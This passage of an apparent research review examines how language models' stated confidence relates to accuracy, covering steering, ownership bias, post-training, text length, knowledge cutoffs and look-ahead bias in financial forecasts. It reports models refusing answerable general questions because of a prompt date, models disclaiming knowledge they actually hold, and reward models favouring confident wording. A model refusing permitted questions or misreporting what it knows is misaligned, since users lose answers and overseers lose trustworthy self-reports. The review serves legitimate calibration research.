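Steering showed that the confidence direction affects what the model writes. In Llama-3.1-8B, it moved average confidence on mathematics problems from 45.3% down to 18.2% or up to 85.8%, depending on the steering strength. Miao and Ungar then set the strength for each problem according to the accuracy that the other probe predicted. ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. It therefore fell by factors of about 3.4 to 10.6, a wider range than the four to seven that Miao and Ungar claim.

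When the prompt asked only for a rating, a different way of calculating the two directions gave a similarity of up to +0.26. When the prompt asked for a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. The paper reports that reasoning about a problem while rating it makes the directions oppose each other. But the second prompt asked for the rating first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reasoning therefore cannot have caused the change, though the instruction to solve the problem may have.

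Training results fit the idea that models have information about whether their answers are correct but don't use it when they report confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to state calibrated confidence cut its expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy barely changed, from 0.345 to 0.358. The paper takes this as a sign that the model learned to express a signal it already had, though the figures alone cannot rule out that training created a new one.

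### Where the accounts conflict

The studies disagree partly because their models were rating different things. Kumaran and colleagues asked for confidence in a finished answer, while Miao and Ungar asked how likely the model was to solve a problem it had not yet attempted, so the rating could not draw on a stored assessment of an answer. Miao and Ungar's result therefore provides little evidence about ratings given after an answer, like those in Chen and colleagues' test.

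The findings conflict more seriously over how far stated confidence depends on correctness. Gemma 3 27B's ratings separated right from wrong answers fairly well, at 0.71, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe components that respond to an answer whether or not it is correct. Both could be true if the model retrieves an informative assessment and the components then raise every rating. A moderate increase would damage calibration but leave the ranking of answers mostly intact. If the increase put nearly every rating at the maximum, it would destroy the ranking too, which might have happened in Gemma 3 4B.

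Weakening the corresponding components in Gemma 3 27B could test this explanation. If it is right, ECE should fall while AUROC stays near 0.71 or improves. If AUROC falls as well, the components must also carry useful information about correctness.

It is also unclear whether models express confidence in words and in numbers through the same process. Kumaran and colleagues found the same pattern at the line break for verbal categories and numbers, whereas Mazzaccara and colleagues could shift Qwen's wording but hardly its numbers. Differences in models and tasks may explain these conflicting results. None of these interventions used a model with more than 27 billion parameters, and it is unknown how well the findings apply to GPT-4 Turbo.

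### The model's own answers

The rating also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open chat models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU. They showed each model a question with one of its four possible answers, and placed the same answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's.

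Models gave an answer higher confidence when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 18.1 percentage points for stated percentages, 26.8 for verbal labels and 15.8 for P(True). The difference varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 in Qwen3 30B.

Kim and Kang compared models' own wrong answers with another model's, with all of the answers appearing in the model's reply. The experiment above instead kept the answer fixed and changed only its apparent author. Together the two experiments suggest that a model's confidence depends both on whether it would have given the answer and on whether the conversation presents the answer as its own.

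Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the second effect an ownership bias. Models may instead doubt answers from users, since a person who asks how likely their answer is to be right may seem unsure. The experiment had no neutral author for comparison. Calibration was better for answers in the user's turn. However, three of the four options were always wrong and the models' ratings were generally too high, so anything that lowered confidence was likely to improve calibration.

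### What post-training changes

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. To measure its effect, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same six models. They tested the tuned versions both with plain text and with the chat format that separates the user's turns from the model's. The table gives ECE on MMLU, averaged over the six models.

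| Confidence measure | Base model | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of each option | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Stated percentage for each option | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The tuned models were worse calibrated on both measures, and most of the difference was present without the chat format. The ECE values for stated percentages look extreme because the models had to rate all four options, only one of which was right. Rating every option at 86% would produce an ECE of 0.61.

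Base models were already badly calibrated when they stated percentages, so post-training cannot be the whole cause of overconfidence. Post-training also does not seem to replace the mechanism that produces the score. Miao and Ungar took the confidence directions from base models and found that they still worked in the tuned versions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering moved average confidence between 11.4% and 95.8%.

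One possible cause is that training rewards confident wording. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores the assistant's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often give higher scores to replies that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct. A model trained on such scores could earn more reward by stating higher confidence without becoming more accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite a different explanation from Xiao and colleagues (2025), that training on human preferences leads a model to concentrate its probability on one answer and neglect the alternatives.

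Comparing base and tuned models cannot show which of these explanations is right, because tuning usually combines supervised training on example replies with reinforcement learning, and either stage could raise confidence. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing versions of the same model saved after each stage. If a biased reward model is the main cause, most of the rise in stated confidence should appear during reinforcement learning, and the rise should shrink when researchers repeat that stage with a reward model that does not favour confident replies.

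## Length and other surface features that move confidence

The tiny link between sentence length and confidence in the earnings forecasts would matter more if it reflected a general tendency for models to be more confident with more text. No published experiment appears to have tested this by lengthening a source's sentences without adding information. Related studies have examined the length of the text a model reads, the answers it gives or judges, and the reasoning it writes before answering. Confidence rises with length in some and falls in others.

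### The text a model reads

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test. It compares a model's confidence in the same piece of reasoning with and without additional context around the problem. The researchers cut the last 64 tokens from the reasoning and asked the model how confident it was. On average, the model was more confident in identical reasoning when the extra context was present, so something about that context must explain the difference. But the extra context adds topics and instructions as well as length, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

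Extra text can also make answers worse. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five open and closed models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Accuracy fell as inputs got longer, in one case by 24.2%, even though the model could still recite the relevant evidence word for word. Accuracy fell even when the padding was only blank space. The experiments did not measure confidence, but if both results hold for the same models, irrelevant padding would raise confidence while lowering accuracy. In the earnings study, by contrast, longer press releases went with smaller errors, presumably because the extra text contained useful information.

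*GreekMMLU* (2026), a set of exam questions in Greek, provides evidence against a general effect. Correlations between question length and the model's confidence were close to zero, both for a Llama model adapted to Greek and for general models such as Llama-3.1-70B. However, this cannot rule out an effect as small as the one in the earnings study, where a t-statistic of 2.11 in a sample of 7,114 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.025.

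The subject of the extra text also affects confidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested models by adding irrelevant passages to science and trivia questions. Passages from the same question set changed confidence and accuracy more than passages from a set of mathematics problems. If length alone were responsible, passages of similar length should have had similar effects regardless of subject.

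### The answer or explanation

The evidence on whether a longer answer makes a model more confident is indirect. A direct test would require padding the model's own answer with empty words and asking for its confidence again, and no such test appears to have been published.

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) had models choose between true and false answers of different lengths and rate their confidence in the choice. Most models were least likely to be confidently wrong when the answers were 90 to 120 words long. When a small Llama model and Qwen 14B chose the false answer, their confidence generally declined as answers got longer. Phi-4 14B stayed fairly confident even when it was wrong. These results don't suggest that confidence rises steadily with length, but the models were rating their choice between answers they had not written.

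*Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested whether stated confidence predicts correctness after controlling for response length, using regressions on 12 models. On a harder set of questions, higher confidence was still associated with more correct answers in all 12. On a standard set, the relation was statistically significant in at least seven. Length therefore does not fully explain the link between confidence and correctness, though it could still influence confidence. The models' self-reported effort predicted correctness slightly better than their confidence did, with more effort accompanying more errors.

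Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, measured both explanation length and confidence. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had to explain each failure of a software tool immediately after it happened. Explanations were longest, at 28.4 words, when 5% of calls failed, and shrank to between 17 and 19 words at the three lowest failure rates. Confidence rose unevenly from about 53% at the highest failure rate to the 70s to 90s at the lowest. The most confident reports did not come with the longest explanations. This is weak evidence, because the failure rate also varied and Mao did not measure whether the explanations were correct.

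### The reasoning before the answer

Researchers have most studied the length of the reasoning that many recent models write before they answer. Longer reasoning usually goes with wrong answers. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), wrong answers on the MATH set of competition problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens, while right ones averaged fewer than 3,000. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found the same pattern in nearly all the models it covered, and models running out of space did not fully explain it.

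Stated confidence also tends to fall as reasoning gets longer. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) examined eight models on two sets of difficult science questions, GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA. Longer reasoning went with lower accuracy and confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Calibration error was roughly stable up to 10,000 tokens. Beyond that, it rose modestly in the smaller models, whose confidence did not fall enough to match their lower accuracy.

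Training can strengthen the relation between length and confidence. After the confidence training in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), models wrote nearly five times as much for their least confident answers as the untrained model typically did. Much of the extra text was self-checking.

These comparisons are between different questions, and difficult questions probably lead to long reasoning, low confidence and more errors. It doesn't follow that a model would become less confident if it reasoned for longer about the same question. To test whether it would, researchers have varied the thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may use for reasoning.

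*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with different reasoning budgets. The model read 300 statements from reports by the UN's climate panel and guessed how confident the panel's experts were in each, on a four-step scale. Its average rating was 6% too high with no reasoning and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to a peak of 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget of 24,576.

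Lacombe and colleagues conclude that overconfidence worsens with longer reasoning budgets, but the increase they quantify occurs within the first 2% of the range they tested. Accuracy estimates from 300 statements also have a standard error of almost three percentage points, so the early gain could be due to chance. More importantly, the model was rating experts' confidence in a statement, not its confidence in its own answer. The experiment shows that reasoning can raise judgements of certainty, but this may not carry over to self-reported confidence.

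Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, suggest that reasoning might have this effect because a model settles on a guess early and then writes reasoning that supports it, which makes the guess look better founded than it is. Their experiment does little to support this idea. It used 47 trick questions, and only 574 of 1,368 requests produced a usable response. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are also inconsistent. Average confidence was reportedly more than 25 points above accuracy at every reasoning budget, yet the reported ECE was 0.104 for short reasoning, 0.050 for medium and 0.015 for long. ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the same answers. If correct, these ECE figures would also mean that calibration improved as reasoning got longer.

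*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives a better example. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was the wrong year. With more reasoning, wrong final answers also tended to appear earlier in the text and to recur more often.

Longer reasoning had the opposite effect in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), making models more cautious. The paper used problems with several correct solutions, where a model can be wrong by missing some of them. When models reasoned only briefly, their confidence stayed high on harder problems even though they found a smaller share of the solutions. This difference between tasks may arise because searching for more solutions shows a model how many it had missed, while thinking longer about a forgotten date gives it no new information.

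Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, stopped models at 11 points between the start and end of their reasoning and asked each time for an answer and a confidence rating. On trivia questions, where accuracy changed little, the calibration of reasoning models mostly improved as they reasoned. Ordinary chat models showed no such trend, and the calibration of some got worse. Forcing reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait," at the end did not reliably improve their calibration further.

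Yoon and colleagues then edited the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked the model to answer again. The table shows the results on TriviaQA.

| Reasoning supplied to the model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Expressions of doubt removed | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Alternatives and backtracking removed | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

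Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" made the model overconfident without changing its accuracy. It then reported almost nothing but 95% or 65%, and its ratings ranked answers slightly better than before. Removing the alternatives that the model had considered and rejected shortened the reasoning and almost quadrupled the calibration error. If longer text simply made the model more confident, this cut should have lowered its confidence. The error more likely grew because confidence rose once the model's reasons for doubt were removed. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to matter more than its length.

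### Why token probabilities fall with length

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. At 0.95 per token, a ten-token answer has a probability of about 0.60 and a forty-token answer about 0.13. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore accept the short answer and reject the long one, whether or not they are true.

The usual remedy, the geometric mean, is a form of length normalization:

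$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{L} p_t\right)^{1/L}$$

Here *L* is the number of tokens and *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability of token *t*. Both answers now score 0.95. But suppose each answer contains one doubtful token, such as a year that the model gave a probability of 0.10, and every other token has a probability of 0.99.

| Answer | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
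| 40 tokens at 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| 9 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| 39 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

The year is equally doubtful in both answers, but the longer one has a much higher normalized score because its thirty extra predictable tokens raise the average. Normalization can therefore reverse the original bias, making padded answers look more certain.

A single average also makes little sense for a paragraph that is partly right and partly wrong. *LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) uses the geometric mean only for phrases and sentences. For paragraphs, it uses another model to list the separate claims and find the passage that makes each one, then scores each passage on its own. This reduces the dilution by predictable words but does not remove it, since a claim can still contain many of them and one doubtful name.

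Averages over tokens can also change for reasons unrelated to length. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 scores based on token probabilities, agreement between repeated outputs, or both. It compared them before and after fine-tuning on six models and three tasks. The scores became worse at sorting good outputs from bad ones in 112 of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, and better in 104. They depended on an output's similarity to the training data as well as on its quality. A normalized score of 0.9 may therefore mean different things in two versions of the same model.

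Stated confidence is not calculated by multiplying token probabilities. A model can write "90%" after ten words or after a thousand, so it must have learned any dependence on length.

### Personas, certain wording and further debate

Other features, such as the persona that a prompt assigns, can change confidence without a matching change in accuracy. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as people of different races, genders and ages. The models' stated confidence changed in line with stereotypes, while their accuracy stayed the same. The models were apparently imitating the confidence they associated with each persona. Telling a model to act as an expert, a common practice, could therefore change its confidence scores without improving its forecasts.

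Phrases that express certainty can lower a model's accuracy while slightly raising its confidence in the answers it gets right. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added 50 different phrases to trivia questions, so that GPT-3 had to continue from wording such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's". Accuracy averaged 47% after hesitant phrases and 40% after phrases expressing certainty. Among the questions that GPT-3 got right, however, the probability of the right answer was slightly higher after phrases expressing certainty in three of the four sets of questions, for example 55% against 53% on TriviaQA. These were token probabilities, and Zhou and colleagues did not ask GPT-3 to state its confidence.

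Lacombe and colleagues also rephrased their request for confidence ratings, and the results were largely unchanged. The experiment by Yoon and colleagues, in which the doubtful phrases were in the model's own reasoning, is still the clearest recent evidence that wording can affect stated confidence alone.

Further rounds of argument can also raise confidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates between pairs drawn from ten models. After each of three speeches, the models privately estimated their chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9% to 77.7% and then to 83.3%. Since only one side can win, the average over both sides should be 50%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with estimates of at least 75%.

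Differences in ability cannot explain this, because confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the prompt said that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Reasoning models were no less overconfident than the others here, although they were less overconfident on the trivia questions above.

Part of the increase may come from when the models gave their estimates. Each model did so after writing its own speech but before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, so its latest arguments were always unanswered. A model that judged only by the text in front of it would fail to allow for this. The transcript also got longer every round, and the experiment did not separate the effect of length from that of new arguments. Replacing a round with neutral text of the same length would separate them.

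### Where a length effect could come from

One possible explanation is that models imitate how people write when they are sure. This fits the results on personas and the overconfidence that followed when Yoon and colleagues removed the expressions of doubt. Zhou and colleagues also found that in a popular set of training texts, hesitant phrases were associated with answers on question-and-answer sites, and phrases expressing certainty with questions. That might explain why "I'm certain it's" led to fewer correct answers. But imitation explains little about the effect of length unless confident people write longer sentences, and they may well write shorter ones, since people who are unsure often add qualifications.

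Another possibility is that training rewards answers for looking thorough, as some evidence suggests automatic judges do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) expanded 50 answers with detail that added no new facts. It reports that three judge models preferred the padded versions, with a bias of +0.24 to +0.44, where zero would mean no preference. The same judges could usually tell a complete answer from a truncated one, so they recognized quality but also gave credit for padding.

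Reward models are less consistent. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. One picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise, including one that scored 81.2% on concise solutions and 56.2% on verbose ones. A reward for long answers would also only teach a model to write more. To teach it to report higher confidence after longer answers, training would have to reward length and stated confidence in combination. The explanation also fits the earnings study poorly, because the sentences there came from companies, not from the model.

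A third possibility is that length is a valid cue in some tasks and models carry it over to others. Models do use rough cues like this. When Lacombe and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 to rate all 300 climate statements at once, it wrote a short program that looked for words such as "very likely" and "suggest". The program was right 40.7% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. A model that had learned to trust detailed sources, such as the longer press releases in the earnings study, might also give some credit to long sentences. Longer reasoning, by contrast, usually indicates a harder problem, and confidence falls.

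This explanation best explains why length has different effects in different settings. Its weakness is that it can fit almost any result unless researchers first establish how length relates to accuracy in the tasks a model learned from. The evidence for it is circumstantial, and chance remains a serious alternative explanation for an effect as small as the one in the earnings forecasts.

An experiment could separate the three explanations by padding the source sentences, keeping the forecast fixed, and asking for confidence at successive stages of a model's training. If rewards are responsible, the effect should appear or grow during reinforcement learning. If the model is imitating confident writers, the effect should already exist in the base model and should weaken when the sentences are equally long but more hesitant.

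To test whether the model carries over a length cue from training, researchers could train two copies of it to report calibrated confidence, one on tasks where longer texts go with right answers and one on tasks where they go with wrong answers. Both copies would then report their confidence in the padded earnings sentences, which neither had seen in training. Only the carried-over cue explanation predicts that padding would raise confidence in the first copy and lower it in the second.

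## What happens to confidence when the model lacks information

GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence in its earnings forecasts barely changed after its knowledge cutoff (a coefficient of +0.001). Other models often react to missing information, and some refuse nearly every question about events after their cutoff. How a model responds depends largely on what information it lacks and whether anything in the prompt reveals the gap.

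### Three kinds of missing information

An outcome may be later than the training data, as when a model trained up to October 2023 predicts a share price in 2024. How far confidence should fall then depends on how much the model relied on memory before the cutoff. Suppose it remembers the outcome in a share *m* of earlier cases and predicts the rest with accuracy *a*. After the cutoff it can only predict, so its accuracy drops by

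$$\bigl[m + (1-m)\,a\bigr] - a = m\,(1-a)$$

Suppose a model predicts 55% of outcomes correctly when it doesn't remember them. If it remembers 90% of outcomes from before its knowledge cutoff, its accuracy drops by about 40 points after the cutoff, and its confidence should drop with it. If it remembers only 2%, both should drop by less than one point.

Background knowledge may also be out of date. A model may not know that a company has lost its largest customer since the training data ended. This affects some forecasts more than others and gets worse with time, so confidence should decline gradually after the cutoff.

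Finally, a model may never have learned a fact that was public long before its cutoff, because few texts mentioned it. Its confidence should then fall to the level of a guess. The model can't identify such cases by date, so it has to recognise that a name or event is unfamiliar.

A direct question about a missing fact exposes the gap in the model's knowledge, because the model has nothing else to work from. The gap can go unnoticed when the model is given a full document. A press release, for example, supplies sales figures, profits and management's comments, so the model can complete every step of the task even if its knowledge of the industry is out of date.

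### GPT-4o with and without an article

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o in both situations, using token probabilities to measure confidence. In one test, they asked for the daily return of a major stock index on a given date between 2018 and 2023. The prompt contained no other information, so an accurate answer had to come from memory. On a scale with a maximum of 0.5, average confidence was above 0.45 when the answer was almost exact and about 0.25 when it was further off. GPT-4o's confidence was therefore higher for returns it remembered than for returns it made up.

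That scale, the distance of a probability from one half, suits a choice between two letters better than this task. When the answer is a number, a wild guess with a probability of 5% scores 0.45, the same as a near-certain answer with a probability of 95%. Some very uncertain guesses may therefore have raised the average score for inaccurate answers, so the real separation could be wider than reported.

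The other test used the good-or-bad news task. Average confidence was slightly higher in the year after GPT-4o's October 2023 cutoff than in the year before, but the difference was not statistically significant. The pattern was similar for the most heavily covered and most valuable companies, whose share-price movements were the most likely to appear in the training data.

Chen and colleagues find this reassuring, because if GPT-4o had been recalling how share prices moved, its confidence should have dropped when there was nothing left to recall. In the earnings study, however, equally flat confidence was a sign of failure. Flat confidence is miscalibrated only if accuracy fell, and the comparison of the two years covered only confidence. If GPT-4o remembered almost none of the share-price movements, *m* was close to zero, and neither accuracy nor confidence should have changed much. Settling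 this would require comparing the share of correct classifications in the two years.

GPT-4o reacts very differently to the same cutoff when it has no article to read. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. Answers from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o became sharply worse for events after the end of October 2023, and the model declined to answer 99% of the questions about those events. Refusals and token probabilities are different measures, but the contrast suggests that GPT-4o can respond to missing knowledge when a question exposes it.

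### Refusals after the cutoff

Many other models from 2025 also refused more often after their cutoffs. Grok-4's refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99% of questions about events after its cutoff. A high refusal rate is useful only if the model refuses the questions it would have got wrong. Pęzik and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with a reference answer. If every refusal scored zero, dividing a model's average score by the share of questions it attempted gives a rough average score for the questions it answered.

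| Model | Refusals before cutoff | Refusals after cutoff | Score per attempt before | Score per attempt after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.8% | 95.1% | 1.75 | about 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.9% | 32.2% | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 12.6% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

For Claude Sonnet 4, "before" means February 2023 to December 2024, when its knowledge was already patchier than for earlier years. It scored about half marks on the few later questions it attempted, so it was fairly good at picking the ones it could answer. But it also refused almost half the questions about the preceding two years. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b still attempted two-thirds of the questions about the period after its cutoff and got most of them wrong.

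The prompt told the models to write "I don't know" if they did not know the answer, so the results show what models do when they are invited to abstain. When a prompt requires a forecast and a confidence score, as in the earnings study, models can express doubt only through the score.

A model's stated confidence may be a worse guide than its decision to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence helped predict when a model would abstain, even after accounting for token-probability confidence. But stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for rescaled token probabilities.

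### Whether models know where their knowledge ends

Models often give the wrong date when asked for their own knowledge cutoff. Grok-4 gave November 2023, although its developer states November 2024 and its answers to news questions remained good until late 2024. The model gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, whereas OpenAI states July 2024 and Pęzik and colleagues estimated September 2023.

A model's behaviour on individual questions is a better guide. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about US inflation, interest rates, share prices and similar figures. In one version of the test, the model had to pick the right value from a short list. In another, the list included every value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing. The paper then used each model's accuracy over time to estimate when its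 knowledge ended. It left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, so chance accuracy was about 27%.

| Model | Disclaimed before knowledge ended | Disclaimed after | Accuracy on disclaimed facts before | Accuracy on disclaimed facts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 100% | 75% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 96% | 53% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 97% | 37% | 32% |
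| Llama-3.3-70B | 22% | 78% | 31% | 27% |

GPT-5 did not claim to know any facts from after its knowledge ended. Its accuracy and its claims of knowledge both dropped off in the third quarter of 2024, in line with OpenAI's stated cutoff. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o did almost as well. Llama-3.3-70B did much worse and continued to claim knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy fell to about chance in mid-2021.

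The size of such a gap depends on how researchers define the end of a model's knowledge. With a looser threshold, GPT-4o's gap grew from one quarter to six, while Llama's stayed at six or seven. The gap also depends on the type of fact. Pęzik and colleagues estimated Llama's cutoff at October 2023 from news questions, more than two years later than the estimate from financial figures. A major news event may appear in thousands of texts within weeks, whereas an exact monthly exchange rate may take years to appear often enough for a model to learn it. A single cutoff date is therefore a poor guide to whether a model knows a particular fact from the preceding two years.

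A model may also refuse because of a date in its prompt, without detecting any gap in its memory. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) notes that Llama's standard chat format gives December 2023 as the knowledge cutoff, one line above today's date. When the researchers changed the second date, two Llama models lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy in 18 combinations of date and test. In those cases, 11% to 52% of replies contained a refusal or questioned the date. Four other model families also had a cutoff line and a date in their prompts, but showed no significant loss from refusals.

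The date is a valid cue when a question concerns an event after the cutoff, but in these tests it caused models to refuse general questions that they could answer under another date. Refusal rates after a cutoff may therefore overstate how well a model can detect gaps in its memory. Researchers could test whether refusals come from the date or from detected gaps by changing the stated cutoff and checking whether the refusals move with it.

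### Asking what a model remembers to detect look-ahead bias

If models reliably indicated when they lacked information, researchers could detect look-ahead bias by questioning them. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name and a date, and asked whether its share price had gone up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". They added the probabilities of "up" and "down" to measure the model's self-reported recall of the outcome. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when news of a government loan sent its shares up by about 318%, "up" alone had a probability of 0.9999.

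The combined probability that Llama gave to "up" and "down" fell to almost zero after its December 2023 cutoff, never reaching 0.0001 in 7,806 queries about 2024. This is a very clear case of a model abstaining when it doesn't know an outcome, though a model that simply compared the date in the question with the cutoff date stated in its prompt would probably change just as completely.

For events before its knowledge cutoff, Llama's claim to remember was weak evidence that it did. Gao and colleagues report that complete certainty of "up" went with a next-day return only 0.26 percentage points higher than no preference did. If Llama had remembered these days, the difference should have been about as large as a typical daily rise, usually more than 1% for individual shares. It must therefore have been wrong about many days it claimed to remember. Qian and colleagues also found that it was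 right about only 58% of the facts it claimed to know.

The measure can still reveal look-ahead bias. Llama's readings of news headlines predicted share returns better for days with higher self-reported recall. On average, a more positive reading was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the measure added 0.067 points to that difference. This extra predictive power disappeared in 2024, as expected if it came from memory.

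A model's denial that it knows something is harder to interpret. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o review finance papers from 2024 conferences and compared its scores with whether the papers were later published in leading journals. When asked whether each paper had been published, GPT-4o said it did not know for 90% of them. Lu and colleagues conclude that its scores did not come from remembered outcomes. This is reasonable for GPT-4o, because its stated cutoff was before the conferences and, in Qian and colleagues' test, its accuracy on facts it said it did not know was not far above chance.

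The same denial from GPT-5, which Lu and colleagues also tested, would be much weaker evidence that the model lacked the information. GPT-5 was right about 75% of the facts from before its cutoff that it claimed not to know. It was especially unlikely to claim knowledge of share prices, where it picked the right value 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5%. As a precaution, Lu and colleagues also dropped two papers that had been submitted or online before GPT-5's cutoff and whose journals it could name.

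Some of these denials may be accurate. A model that remembers only that inflation was about 3% might pick 3.0% from a list of four values without knowing the exact figure. Even a rough memory like this would bias a test of forecasting ability, because a real forecaster has no memory of the outcome.

Telling a model to answer as if it were an earlier date does not solve the problem either. This instruction cut the share of answers in which GPT-5 claimed prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. The model still had the same information but described its answers as predictions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that stated cutoffs are also unreliable, because a model's knowledge can extend a few months past them. The model's release date is a safer limit, unless someone has since added newer information to its system prompt.

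### Forecasts of later events

Many forecasting benchmarks avoid look-ahead bias by using only questions that resolve after the models' cutoffs. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), for example, used 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all from July to September 2024. Such a benchmark can show whether a model is overconfident about future events, but not whether its confidence dropped at the cutoff, because it has no questions from before the cutoff.

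Comparing a model's accuracy before and after its knowledge cutoff requires similar questions in both periods. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested GPT-5 and three older models without search and found that forecasting ability depended on the kind of question. If more of the later questions are of a difficult kind, accuracy can fall even when the cutoff has no effect.

Web search complicates the comparison further because it can supply the information the model lacks. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) divided 500 questions by whether the relevant publication appeared before or after each model's cutoff, and tested models with and without search. Search improved the Brier score from 0.238 to 0.025 in one case and worsened it from 0.350 to 0.487 in another.

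A score of 0.025 is so good that the model may have found the published result. A score of 0.487 is far worse than the 0.25 that would result from always giving 50% confidence, so the model must have been confidently wrong much of the time. Search results can apparently make a model more certain without making it more accurate, much as the press releases gave GPT-4 Turbo enough material for a confident forecast.

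Leaked answers do not always explain good results with search. In the Metaculus study, the models received news articles with each question. For the full set, the researcher collected the articles after the questions had resolved. For 200 questions, the models received articles from the day each question opened. Their scores on these 200 questions did not differ significantly from their scores on the full set.

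A model's stated confidence can also reflect a probability it found elsewhere. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models on prediction-market questions, where the market price reflects the crowd's estimate. When the models could see the price, they all moved towards it but did not reliably beat it. A well-calibrated forecast would then reflect the market more than the model's awareness of what it does not know. The main tests therefore hid the price. They also scored a refusal as a forecast of 50%, so a model could limit its losses by abstaining when it had no useful evidence.

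### Facts the model never learned

Models handle gaps in their knowledge of obscure facts less well than gaps created by a knowledge cutoff, which has a date. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after answering each question. Two annotators then sorted 200 wrong answers by cause. Answers with invented facts had the highest average confidence, at 0.837 before answering and 0.758 afterwards. Confidence was lower when the model simply lacked the knowledge, and lowest when its reasoning was at fault.

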